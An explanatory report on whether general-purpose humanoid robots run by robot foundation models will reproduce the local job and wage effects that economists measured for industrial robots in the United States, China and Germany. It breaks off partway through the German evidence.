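# Will general-purpose robots repeat the local labor market effects of industrial robots?

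## Industrial robots, general-purpose robots and the question at issue

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms that factories use mainly for welding, painting and moving parts. They have spread steadily since the 1990s, especially in car plants, and economists have measured what happened to jobs and wages in the places that used them most. They found losses in the United States, factory losses offset by gains in services in Germany, and net gains in Japan. Robotics companies now also sell humanoid and wheeled machines that a single large AI model can control across many tasks. Whether these general-purpose robots will affect towns and regions in the same way depends partly on how they differ from industrial robots.

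### The industrial robot

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A manipulator is in practice an arm with a tool at its end, and an axis is a direction in which the arm can turn or slide. Being "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" distinguishes a robot from a machine such as a stamping press. An arm that welded doors can stack boxes if it is given a new program and a new tool. The definition does not require the machine to see or to choose what to do next.

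A welding cell in a car plant is the classic example of industrial robots at work. A conveyor or a worker loads steel panels into a fixture, a heavy frame that clamps the metal in the same place every time. One or more six-axis arms stand beside it. An engineer has guided each arm through the job with a handheld control and stored the position of every weld, and the controller replays that sequence for each car body. The arms would hit anyone in their path, so a fence surrounds the cell, and opening its gate stops them. The work is fast and exact because engineers have removed almost all variation from it, but an arm will weld the wrong spot if a panel is a centimeter out of place.

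When a car plant changes to a new model, it needs new fixtures and a new robot program. A system integrator, a firm that installs, programs and maintains robots for factories, often does this work. The expense is worthwhile when a factory makes the same product in very large numbers, which is a large part of why industrial robots clustered in a few industries, and therefore in the towns where those industries are.

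### How a robot foundation model works

A general-purpose robot is a humanoid or mobile robot that its owner can move between many tasks and sites without re-engineering each one. It is a form of embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the field where AI agents and classical robots overlap, which excludes chatbots because they have no body and welding arms because they cannot reason. They concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device.

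A trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, contrasts with the welding cell. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, humanoid robots from Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into sorted containers, with no fixture to hold the brackets in place. Google DeepMind, whose models ran the robots, reported a 96% success rate but not the number of attempts or the working speed, so the figure is of little use for comparing the robots with a worker over a full shift.

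The software in such a machine is a robot foundation model, a large neural network that turns camera input and a command into movements. The network is trained on many robots, tasks, images and instructions. One of the best documented models is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The company started with Gemma 3, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that had already been trained to connect pictures with words. It then attached a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the "action expert", that outputs movements.

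The combined model learns to move mostly from demonstrations. A person steers a robot by remote control, or teleoperation, through a job such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the parameters to maximize the average log probability, log π(a | o, C), that the model gives the recorded movements. Here a is the next short stretch of movement, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the context, which includes the written instruction.

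Physical Intelligence also trained on lower-quality data, including failed attempts and runs that earlier models had carried out without a human operator. Without labels, this data would teach the model an average of good and bad technique. So people scored the quality of each run from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches with mistakes, and these labels became part of C. When the robot is working, its operators set the labels to the top score and "no mistake". Ai and colleagues tested the method by leaving out either the labels or the robots' own runs. The model performed worse in both cases on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and the largest drop was in successes per hour.

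Teleoperation is a slow way to collect data, because every hour of data takes an hour of someone's time and a robot. Video of people working with their hands is far easier to collect, but it contains no motor commands. GR00T 2, which the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced in November 2026, can still learn from ordinary video because it predicts both the robot's movement and the camera images that will follow from it, and video can train the image prediction. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues for this design on the grounds that a model built on pictures and text learns to describe a scene, while a robot has to predict what will happen when the gripper closes. Models that have not learned to do this often fail when the lighting or the position of an object changes.

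*英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports about 403,000 hours of first-person human video for GR00T 2, compared with 23,500 hours of teleoperation and 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a handheld gripper. In a controlled comparison, adding human video raised the robots' progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes EgoScale, an earlier experiment that used only about 4 hours of robot data. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The robot hand in that experiment was shaped much like a human hand, and the survey does not establish how much of the gain depended on this similarity.

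Simulation lets robots get practice that would be slow or destructive on real machines. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes NVIDIA software that trains thousands of virtual robots in parallel, with physics detailed enough to cover cables and cloth. The robots attempt a task repeatedly, and training strengthens the movements that succeeded. Perlo and colleagues point out that models trained only in simulation often behave differently in the physical world, a weakness known as the "reality gap".

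Fitting the trained model to a particular job replaces the programming that a welding cell needs. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. The average success rate was 40% without any demonstration, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. According to 易, the five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and the retraining took about half an hour on one graphics card. A system integrator's work on a new cell takes far longer. But 易 notes that neither GR00T 2 nor its rivals have shown long, stable operation in complex industrial settings, which welding cells do routinely.

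π0.7 controls a robot by repeating a short cycle. A planning model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw how the scene should look a few seconds later, which specifies details that the words leave out, such as where the gripper should hold the handle. The main model takes in this picture and the current step, along with images from up to four cameras and the positions of the joints. The action expert then produces a batch of 50 movement commands, starting from random numbers and refining them in five passes. For a robot that accepts 50 commands a second, a batch is one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to the next batch, which is made from newer images. Its movements can therefore change if somebody moves a cup, because it isn't following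 a stored sequence.

Ai and colleagues also ran the model on a pair of UR5e arms, for which the training data contained no laundry folding. The arms folded T-shirts about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at steering them by remote control. The UR5e is an ordinary six-axis arm that fits the ISO definition of an industrial robot. So industrial and general-purpose robots differ mostly in the engineering that each new job requires, and a factory could go from one to the other without buying a humanoid.

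### How many robots there are

Industrial robots far outnumber general-purpose robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had a record 5 million in use, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. IFR collects data from nearly all suppliers and estimates how many robots are still in use at the end of each year.

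| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| World | more than 600,000 | +11% |

Much of the evidence on robots and jobs comes from the United States, Japan and Germany, which together accounted for only about a sixth of these installations. China accounted for 59%. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers already run around 2 million industrial robots. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so any effects industrial robots have on jobs will continue alongside those of any newer machines.

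IFR separately counts service robots, which do useful work for people or equipment in private or professional use. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a repost of IFR's release. This is an annual figure, so it should be compared with the 600,000 installations, not the stock of 5 million. Nearly half of the professional robots shipped, 117,500, were for transport and logistics, followed by hospitality and cleaning.

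Few of these are general-purpose machines. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) describes professional service robots as usually built for one specific task. A floor scrubber, for example, cannot carry parcels. Sales of full-size humanoids were about 7,000 in 2025, roughly one for every 85 new industrial robots.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

A robot's net effect on employment is the sum of several effects, which a small factory can illustrate. Suppose 30 people make bicycle racks. Ten weld, and the other 20 cut, paint and pack. A rack costs $40 to make: $10 for welding, $20 for the other labor and $10 for steel.

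The factory buys a robot that takes over all the welding. If the factory still makes the same number of racks, it needs ten fewer workers. This is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did.

Now suppose the robot welds a rack for $7. The cost saving is the percentage by which a robot does a task more cheaply than a worker, after adjusting for speed and quality, and here it is 30%. The whole rack costs $37, or 7.5% less. If the factory passes this saving on and customers order 10% more racks, it needs 10% more cutting, painting and packing, which means two more workers. Customers who would have bought a rack anyway have $3 left to spend on something else, which supports jobs elsewhere, quite possibly in another town. Both the extra orders and the extra spending are part of the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labor when cheaper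 production raises output and spending.

Later, the factory starts to offer made-to-measure racks and hires two people to visit sites and agree on designs with customers. This is the new-task effect, because the work is new to the factory and people do it better than machines.

The factory ends up with 24 workers instead of 30. Extra orders alone would have replaced all ten welding jobs only if it had sold 50% more racks, which a 7.5% price cut is unlikely to achieve. If the robot instead welded a rack for $2, racks would cost 20% less. Customers who responded to price as before would then order about 27% more of them, bringing back five jobs rather than two. Both robots displace ten welders, but the cheaper one creates much more demand for the other workers. Economists have built this reasoning into a formal model of tasks, and forecasts for general-purpose robots depend partly on the size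 of the cost saving.

### Local labor markets and exposure to robots

Economists estimate the effects of robots by comparing local labor markets, areas within which most people both live and work. US studies divide the mainland into 722 of these, called commuting zones. Some regions took in many robots and others hardly any, while all had the same interest rates and national laws. National employment is harder to interpret because it also changes with recessions, imports and the age of the population, and there is no robot-free version of the country to compare it with. Workers who lose a job tend to look for the next one near home, so a loss of demand for their labor should show up in local employment and wages.

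IFR publishes robot statistics by country and customer industry, for about 40 countries, but not for local labor markets. Researchers instead predict local robot growth with a measure called exposure to robots. For each industry, they multiply the national growth in robots per thousand workers by the industry's share of local jobs, then add up the results.

Suppose carmakers add five robots per thousand workers, food producers add one and nobody else adds any. A town with 20% of its jobs in cars and 10% in food has an exposure of 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 1, or 1.1 robots per thousand workers. A town with 2% in cars and 10% in food has an exposure of 0.2. If employment then falls further in the car town, and no other difference between the towns explains this, dividing the gap in employment change by the difference in exposure gives an estimate of the effect of one more robot per thousand workers.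 This is a shift-share design, which combines nationwide changes in industries with each region's earlier industry mix. Researchers use the earlier mix because robots may have changed the later one.

The method compares places, so it misses effects that are the same everywhere, such as the gain when robots make cars cheaper for everybody or a loss that hits every town equally. This is a minor problem for industrial robots, which are concentrated in car plants. It would be a serious problem for general-purpose robots, because they might work in warehouses, hospitals and hotels everywhere, leaving few unexposed places for comparison. IFR also reports humanoids with service robots, so a measure of exposure based on its industrial robot figures would miss them.

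Views on how general-purpose robots will affect local labor markets fall into roughly four groups. Some economists expect the American pattern to recur, with lasting losses in the places most exposed. Others look to Germany and Japan and expect jobs to shift between firms and industries, with little or no fall in their total number. A third group expects larger, nationwide effects, because machines that can learn most physical tasks would leave people who lose their jobs with few others to move into. Perlo and colleagues suggest that embodied AI with human-level general intelligence could automate all physical labor. The fourth group expects adoption to stay slow and narrow for a long time. Some of the support for this view comes from IFR itself, which says that humanoids are still expensive to train and maintain, that the safety rules for them are unsettled, and that factories in particular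 have little commercial reason to buy them.

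## The view that local job losses will recur: the United States and China

The case that general-purpose robots will reduce jobs and pay in exposed places rests mainly on one study of the United States. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers in a zone's industries lowered the share of residents with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. A study that followed Chinese workers from 2010 to 2016 also found losses, in a poorer country that was adopting robots much faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo also model how a machine can make a factory more productive and still leave the surrounding town with fewer jobs.

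### How a robot can reduce employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat making a product as a set of tasks that must be done in fixed proportions, so painting a bicycle rack well does not make up for missing welds. They arrange each industry's tasks on a line from 0 to 1. Robots can do every task up to a point θ, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. When robotics improves, θ rises. Each industry also uses capital other than robots, such as buildings and presses.

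Below θ a factory can use a robot or a person, so it picks whichever does the task more cheaply. Write W for the wage, R for the cost of a robot over the same time, and γL and γM for the amount of work that a person and a robot get through. The cost saving S is then:

S = 1 − (R / γM) / (W / γL)

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour, and a robot costs $63 an hour but does the work of three people. The robot does one person's hourly work for $21, so S is 1 − 21/30, or 30%. The dollar amounts are invented, but the two economists use 30% and three in their own calculations. If S is negative, nobody buys the robot.

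The simplest version of the model has a town that trades with nobody and is only starting to use robots. The percentage change in its employment is:

[ −(1 − α + η) + (1 + η) × S − αψ × S ] × exposure / Λ

Exposure is the number of robots per worker needed to do the share of the town's work that robots have newly become able to do. α is the share of production costs that goes on tasks, with the rest going on buildings and other capital. η measures how steeply the local price of robot services rises as factories use more of them. Λ is positive and affects the size of the change but not its direction.

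The displacement effect, −(1 − α + η), does not depend on the saving, S, just as the cheaper and the more expensive robot in the bicycle-rack factory each displaced ten welders. The productivity effect, (1 + η) × S, is proportional to S. The remaining term, −αψ × S, arises because richer households choose to work a little less. Acemoglu and Restrepo set ψ at only 0.02, so this term hardly matters.

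Without it, employment falls whenever the saving S is below (1 − α + η) / (1 + η). With the economists' values of α = 0.67 and η = 0.79, that threshold is about 63%, roughly twice the saving they consider typical. So a robot that is only moderately cheaper than a worker reduces both employment and wages. Extra orders bring back some work, but the factory's buildings and presses do not grow with the orders, and robots become more expensive as more firms want them.

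The threshold is a rough guide, because it comes from the version of the model without trade but uses a value of η from the version with trade. It is also very sensitive to η. If the price of robot services did not rise with use, η would be zero and the threshold would drop to 33%, just above the typical saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the high value of η to the limited local supply of system integrators.

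Trade worsens the effect on a single town. When a plant in Detroit makes cars more cheaply, car buyers in Omaha save money and shareholders across the country collect the profits. But the wages the plant no longer pays would mostly have gone to Detroit's own shops and tradespeople. The fuller version of the model therefore adds a service sector, including builders and hairdressers, that sells only to local customers and loses business when the town's factory workers lose pay.

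The model treats robots differently from most other machines. A faster press or a second building makes workers more productive without taking over a task, so in the model it always raises employment and wages. The model leaves out the new-task effect, but the statistical estimates include it because they count all private-sector employees in a zone, whatever tasks they do.

### Measuring exposure

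The model also determines how to measure exposure. For commuting zone c:

Exposure(c) = Σᵢ ℓ(c,i) × APR(i)

Here ℓ(c,i) is the share of the zone's jobs that industry i provided at the start. APR(i) is the industry's "adjusted penetration of robots":

APR(i) = ΔM(i) / L(i) − g(i) × M(i) / L(i)

M is the number of robots the industry had at the start, ΔM is the increase, L is its initial number of workers (in thousands) and g is the growth of its output. The subtraction removes the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. If an industry has 10 robots per thousand workers and its output grows by 20%, it needs two more robots per thousand workers to keep making things the same way. If it adds seven, the adjusted figure is five. The adjustment changes little because few industries had many robots in 1993.

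Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated these figures from IFR records for 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. They could not simply use American robot purchases, because other factors affect both purchases and jobs. If a strong union pushed up wages in car plants, carmakers would have reason to buy robots and, separately, to hire fewer people, and a researcher would wrongly blame robots for all the lost jobs. A slump in Detroit would reduce both jobs and robot purchases, leading the researcher to underestimate the jobs lost to robots.

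Their solution was an instrument, a variable related to the outcome only through the cause under study. They averaged each industry's APR across Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, so their robot purchases show which industries the new technology suited. Wage disputes in Michigan would not have led Danish factories to buy robots. The economists left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its path might be a poor guide to the American one. They combined the European figures with each zone's industry mix in 1970.

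The estimate then takes two steps. The first predicts each zone's American robot exposure from the European figures. The prediction works well, as each additional robot per thousand workers on the European measure was associated with 1.15 more on the American one. The second step relates changes in jobs and wages to the predicted exposure, so the result reflects only the part of American robot growth that European industries shared.

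One weakness is that the IFR breaks down its American figures by industry only from 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to scale up the growth from 2004 to 2007 to cover the whole period. When they instead filled in the earlier years from the national total, the estimates barely changed, at 0.40 percentage points for employment and 0.80% for wages.

### Losses in American commuting zones

The main estimates show how a zone with one more robot per thousand workers fared relative to other zones. The economists calculated them for several periods, adjusting for differences in region, population, industry mix, routine jobs and Chinese imports.

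| Period | Change in share of population employed | Change in hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 points | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 points | −1.19% |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 points | −1.60% |

In a zone of 100,000 people, 60,000 of whom work, one more robot per thousand workers is 60 robots. The main estimate is that this lowers the share of people employed by 0.39 percentage points. That is 390 jobs, or 6.5 per robot, which the economists describe as about six. The standard error on the 0.39 is 0.09, so the data are consistent with losses of about 210 to 570 jobs.

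Most of those jobs would have been outside factories. In a closely related estimate, manufacturing accounted for 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall, and local services for the rest. In those proportions, about 140 of the 390 jobs would have been in factories and 250 elsewhere. Employment fell measurably in construction, retail and personal services, which hardly use industrial robots. This fits the model's prediction that displaced factory workers spend less in their own town.

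Factory job losses came in the industries that use the most robots, including cars, plastics, metal products and electronics. Machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders lost the most jobs, with no offsetting gains in other occupations. Men lost more than women, 0.57 points against 0.34, and the women's losses were mostly outside manufacturing. Pay fell mainly in the lower part of the wage distribution, though among people without a college degree the losses reached well into the upper half. The two economists were surprised that even workers with a master's or doctoral degree gained nothing.

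About three-quarters of the additional people without work stopped looking for it, and the rest counted as unemployed. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose in the exposed zones. Few people seem to have moved away. Population fell by about a quarter as much as employment, though the estimates of the population decline are imprecise. House prices and rents also fell. Non-wage income in the exposed zones did not change noticeably, which suggests that many of the people who profited from the robots lived elsewhere.

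The United States as a whole lost less than the local figures imply. Multiplying the local effect by the 120,000 robots that the country added between 1993 and 2007 gives 756,000 lost jobs. But a comparison between zones misses the gains to the car buyers in Omaha and to shareholders elsewhere, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated those gains with the trade version of their model. They found the values of η and of workers' responsiveness to wages that reproduced the local estimates, then used them to calculate the national effect.

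On that calculation, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national share of people employed by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This comes to about 400,000 lost jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The economists advise more caution about these figures than about the local ones, because the national figures depend on assumptions such as the 30% cost saving. The calculation has some support, since it implies that American robot use should have risen by 136%, close to the actual rise of 139%.

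They estimate that rising imports from China lowered local employment by about 2.5 times as much as industrial robots did over the same years. Robots harmed some local labor markets, but there were too few of them to transform the national one.

Over the longer period, 1990 to 2014, the estimated employment effect is smaller, though it still amounts to a cumulative local loss of about four jobs per robot. The wage effect is larger, rising nationally from 0.42% to 0.67%. A possible reason is that pay in the exposed zones kept falling until employers found it worthwhile to hire some people back. If so, a town can recover much of its employment and still be poorer, and employment figures alone would not show the lasting harm.

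### Other explanations for the losses

The industry figures suggest that robots did not go to industries that were already failing. The manufacturers that added the most robots, in cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products, increased their value added by 2% to 4% a year between 1992 and 2007. Textiles and paper added few robots and shrank. Yet the industries that adopted robots reduced their demand for labor. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a wage bill about 1% lower and a drop of 0.8 percentage points in the share of the industry's income that went to workers. A strong displacement effect should produce this combination of rising output and falling payrolls.

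Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether the exposed towns were already in decline before most of the robots arrived. They found that exposure to robots after 1993 did not predict changes between 1970 and 1990. The estimated effect on employment was 0.006 points in those earlier decades and −0.45 points after 1990, on the same measure. The earlier effect on wages was also indistinguishable from zero. This test is the strongest reason to think that robots, or something that arrived with them, caused the losses.

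Cheap imports, offshoring and computers also arrived in the same years, but within manufacturing, the industries that adopted the most robots tended to be less exposed to Chinese imports. Controlling for trade with China and Mexico, and for the export strength of Germany, Japan and South Korea, changed the results little. Zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or other capital did not lose jobs, and if anything did slightly better. So the losses are specific to a technology that takes over tasks, as the model predicts.

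Three weaknesses remain. The employment estimate is about 30% smaller without separate controls for the decline of textiles and paper, which was largely unrelated to robots. The result also depends heavily on the car industry, although robots in other industries had a similar estimated effect. Finally, controls cannot rule out an unmeasured shock to the same industries across rich countries, and the European instrument would not help because the shock would affect European factories too.

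### Workers in Chinese cities

China provides a second test under quite different conditions. Its factories had few robots before 2010 and then installed them rapidly, as the national government encouraged their use and several provinces subsidized them. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016. Most Chinese workers also had less schooling than American workers, which might make it harder for them to move into other work.

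In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) used the China Family Panel Studies, a survey of the same people every two years, to follow 7,098 wage workers outside farming from 2010 to 2016. The workers were aged 16 to 59 at the start. The researchers measured each city's exposure much as in the American study, but from the number of robots in use each year and the city's industry mix in 2000. They used average robot adoption in nine European countries as an instrument.

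Unlike the American data, the survey let the economists follow the same workers as robots spread through their cities, and so control for fixed differences between people, such as talent or schooling. They reported effects for a rise of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference between cities and years, so the Chinese figures do not translate directly into jobs per robot.

Such a rise lowered a worker's chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of about 81%. Most of this drop came from higher unemployment. The share of people who left the labor force rose by about 1 point, which fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Among people who kept their jobs, hourly earnings fell by about 8%, but they seem to have made up for this by working 8% more hours a month, and their annual earnings did not change significantly.

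The wage finding is less secure than the employment finding. The economists calculated hourly earnings by dividing self-reported pay by self-reported hours, so errors in the hours distort the hourly figure. The earnings sample is also smaller and stops in 2014, because a fault in the 2016 survey left out many people's incomes. The European instrument predicts exposure much less strongly in this sample. When the economists directly compared each worker's first and last interviews, they found effects in the same direction but a smaller fall in hourly pay.

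As in the United States, the losses fell most heavily on people with the least education. The chance of having a job dropped by 7.2 percentage points for workers who had not gone beyond middle school. The drop was much smaller for those who had finished high school, and there was no clear effect on people with at least three years of college. Workers aged 45 to 59 lost more than younger ones, and men lost more than women.

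Giuntella and colleagues also found that participation in technical training rose in response by 1.1 points, about a quarter more than usual, with nearly all of the increase among workers under 45. Some workers aged 45 to 59 retired early instead. As a check, they looked at political education classes, which teach no job skills, so robots should not affect attendance. They found no change. They also found no sign that workers moved to other cities, so the losses stayed local over these six years.

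*How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the research, found that workers' families kept their spending steady by borrowing about 10% more. They also put more time and money into their children's education. Both responses hide part of the harm for a few years, since the debts come due later.

The Chinese results do not depend on the car industry. Electronics contributes the most to them, and the estimates changed little when the economists removed either electronics or vehicles from the exposure measure, or when they controlled for trade and foreign investment. The main limitation is that everybody in the sample already had a wage job in 2010. The study is therefore more informative about what happens to existing workers than about whether robots create jobs for newcomers, such as people arriving from the countryside. The results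 did hold when the economists widened the sample to all sectors and ages.

### From welding arms to general-purpose robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo cautiously projected the effects of robots under two Boston Consulting Group scenarios for the decade to 2025. In the faster one, the world's stock of robots quadruples and the United States adds 5.25 robots per thousand workers. Their estimates imply that the national share of people employed would then fall by about 1 percentage point, and wage growth would be 2 percentage points lower over the decade. In the slower scenario, the stock grows less than threefold, and the losses are 0.6 points for employment and 1% for wages. The IFR's count of robots more than doubled in the seven years to 2025, which is closer to the slower path. Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that employment and wages could respond differently once robots became common.

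Those scenarios concern industrial robots. The argument for extending the findings to humanoids and mobile robots starts from the model, where the shape of the machine does not matter. Robots affect workers by moving θ, the boundary between tasks that machines can do and tasks that only people can do. If a robot foundation model lets one machine learn packing, sorting and loading, θ moves up in warehouses and shops as well as in car plants. More workers would face displacement, including some in places that industrial robots never reached.

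Evidence on occupations suggests that the same kinds of people would lose out. *What work can robots do?* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, presents an index of how well today's robots can do the tasks in each American job. It finds that the most exposed workers are more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less. Driving and warehouse jobs rank high on the index. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in the jobs that were more exposed to robots. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of commuting zones, because it does not separate the effect of robots from other causes of decline or show whether people who left a shrinking occupation found something better.

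A more specific argument is that the early years of adoption would be the worst for workers, because robots would at first save employers little money. Anthropic estimates that robots can already do about three-quarters of physical tasks, at least in limited settings, but can compete with workers on cost in only 0.3% of all job tasks. For most of the tasks that general-purpose robots might take over, a robot is therefore still more expensive than a person. As robots become cheaper, each of these tasks will pass through a stage in which the robot costs only slightly less. S in the formula above is then close to zero, so the displacement effect operates in full and almost no productivity effect offsets it.

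The same formula limits the argument. If robots keep getting cheaper after they take over a task, S keeps growing and may eventually pass the threshold at which employment rises. In the model, robots that become more productive at tasks they already do always raise employment. The threshold could also be lower than it was for industrial robots. Much of the cost of a welding robot goes to integrators, whose services are scarce, and that scarcity keeps η high. A machine that needs little engineering for each new job would reduce η and lower the threshold from 63% toward 33%. Someone who expects the American pattern to recur has to assume that savings will stay modest or that installation will remain expensive.

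Good results at companies that buy robots would not refute this view. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarizes research on France and Spain in which firms that adopted robots grew at the expense of competitors. A warehouse company could likewise hire more people after buying humanoids while rivals in the same region closed. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, argues that aggregate figures hide the risk of automation by humanoids. A national unemployment rate can stay low while a few towns lose a large part of their work.

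Few people who hold this view expect a sudden collapse in employment. In an essay of July 2026, which Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) presents in Chinese, Acemoglu estimates that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. He is concerned about the direction of AI's development, and warned in an interview, MIT's *Trumponomics* (2026), that it is on a path that displaces labor. With David Autor and Simon Johnson, he has argued for "pro-worker" technologies, which make human skills more valuable. Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026) contrasts such tools with the automatic exchanges that replaced telephone operators. A humanoid built to do a warehouse worker's job, in the same aisles and with the same shelves, resembles those exchanges.

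The number of jobs lost per robot is the part of the American evidence that is hardest to apply elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) uses the US findings to warn about AI-enabled robots, but cautions against applying the coefficients mechanically to humanoids or to other countries. One reason is that an industrial robot in the model does the work of three people, while a humanoid working one shift at a person's pace does the work of one. About three humanoids would therefore be needed to displace as many workers as one industrial robot.

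## The view that jobs will shift and not disappear: Germany and Japan

The argument that general-purpose robots will shift jobs without reducing their number relies on evidence from Germany and Japan, which adopted industrial robots earlier and more heavily than the United States. Between 1994 and 2014, German counties more exposed to robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services. In Japan, industries whose robots became cheaper between 1978 and 2017 bought more robots and also hired more people. Economists who rely on this evidence accept that robots displace workers, but argue that the productivity and new-task effects can be at least as large as the displacement effect, so the American losses were not inevitable.

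### Factory losses and service gains in Germany

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to Germany's 402 counties. Its data are richer than Acemoglu and Restrepo's because German social security records follow each private-sector employee from job to job. Its instrument was robot growth in seven other European countries. Exposure rose by an average of 4.6 robots per thousand workers over 20 years. The increase was between 1.4 and 4.5 in half of the counties, and far larger in a few car-making districts such as Wolfsburg, where Volkswagen is based.

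One more robot per thousand workers lowered a county's manufacturing employment by 0.47% over the period and raised employment in its other sectors by 0.72%. Each robot meant 1.7 fewer factory jobs and 2.0 more jobs elsewhere in the county. The net gain of 0.3 jobs is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Dauth and colleagues describe the loss of factory jobs per robot in Germany as about half the American loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply that American towns lost between two and three factory jobs per robot, so the gap may be narrower. The countries differ more outside the factories, where American towns lost roughly another four jobs per robot and German counties gained two.

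Business services accounted for 0.64 points of the 0.72-point gain in Germany. These are firms that do work such as IT, cleaning and security for other firms under contract. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers accounted for only 0.05 points, and construction and the public sector for almost nothing. The new demand therefore probably came from factories, which bought more services as they became more productive, rather than from local shoppers with more money to spend.

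Some of this gain may be existing jobs reclassified as service jobs. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the statistics record a lost factory job and a new service job, even though the same person may be doing the same work. German companies were outsourcing more work in these years, and Dauth and colleagues think it conceivable that automation sped this up.

The estimates of factory jobs lost and service jobs gained are also less certain than the estimate for total employment. Counties with similar industries tend to do well or badly together, so the 402 counties provide less independent information than 402 unrelated ones would. With conventional standard errors, both the factory loss and the service gain are clearly different from zero. With stricter errors that allow for this similarity, each estimate is only about 1.6 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold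 of about 2. For total employment, even with the larger of the two errors, the range runs from a loss of about four jobs per robot to a gain of between four and five. That range excludes the main American estimate of about six jobs lost, but not the low end of the American range.

Dauth and colleagues checked whether the exposed counties were already in decline before 1994. If anything, factories there had been growing slightly faster than elsewhere. Most of the loss of factory jobs seems to have come late, because an analysis that stops in 2007 gives a loss of only 0.13%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

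The service gains depended heavily on the car industry. Robots in car plants and robots in other factories displaced workers at nearly the same rate, 0.44% and 0.47%. But car robots raised employment outside manufacturing by 0.71%, compared with 0.07% for other robots. Dauth and colleagues infer that the productivity effect was especially large in cars, and suggest that exports helped, because a carmaker that sells worldwide can expand further when its costs fall. Outside the car industry, there is little evidence from Germany that new service jobs made up for lost factory jobs.

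### Fewer openings for young people

Dauth and colleagues used the social security records to see who filled the jobs, sorting each county's 2014 workers by what they had been doing in 1994. The table gives each group's contribution to the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of the sector's employment in 1994.

| Situation in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
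| At the same workplace | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| At another workplace in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labor market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the same county, in the other sector | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Without a job | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

People who already worked in a factory in 1994 became more likely to be at the same plant 20 years later. Those who left had a harder time finding work at another manufacturer. Just over half of the net loss of factory jobs fell on young people who had not yet started work in 1994 and later found fewer factory openings.

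Young people also took most of the new service jobs. Hardly any went to people who had worked in the same county's factories in 1994. The shift from manufacturing to services took place between generations, as school leavers in exposed counties started at IT firms or security contractors instead of on the assembly line. People who moved in from other regions accounted for more than a quarter of the gain, and some of that was presumably a loss to the places they left.

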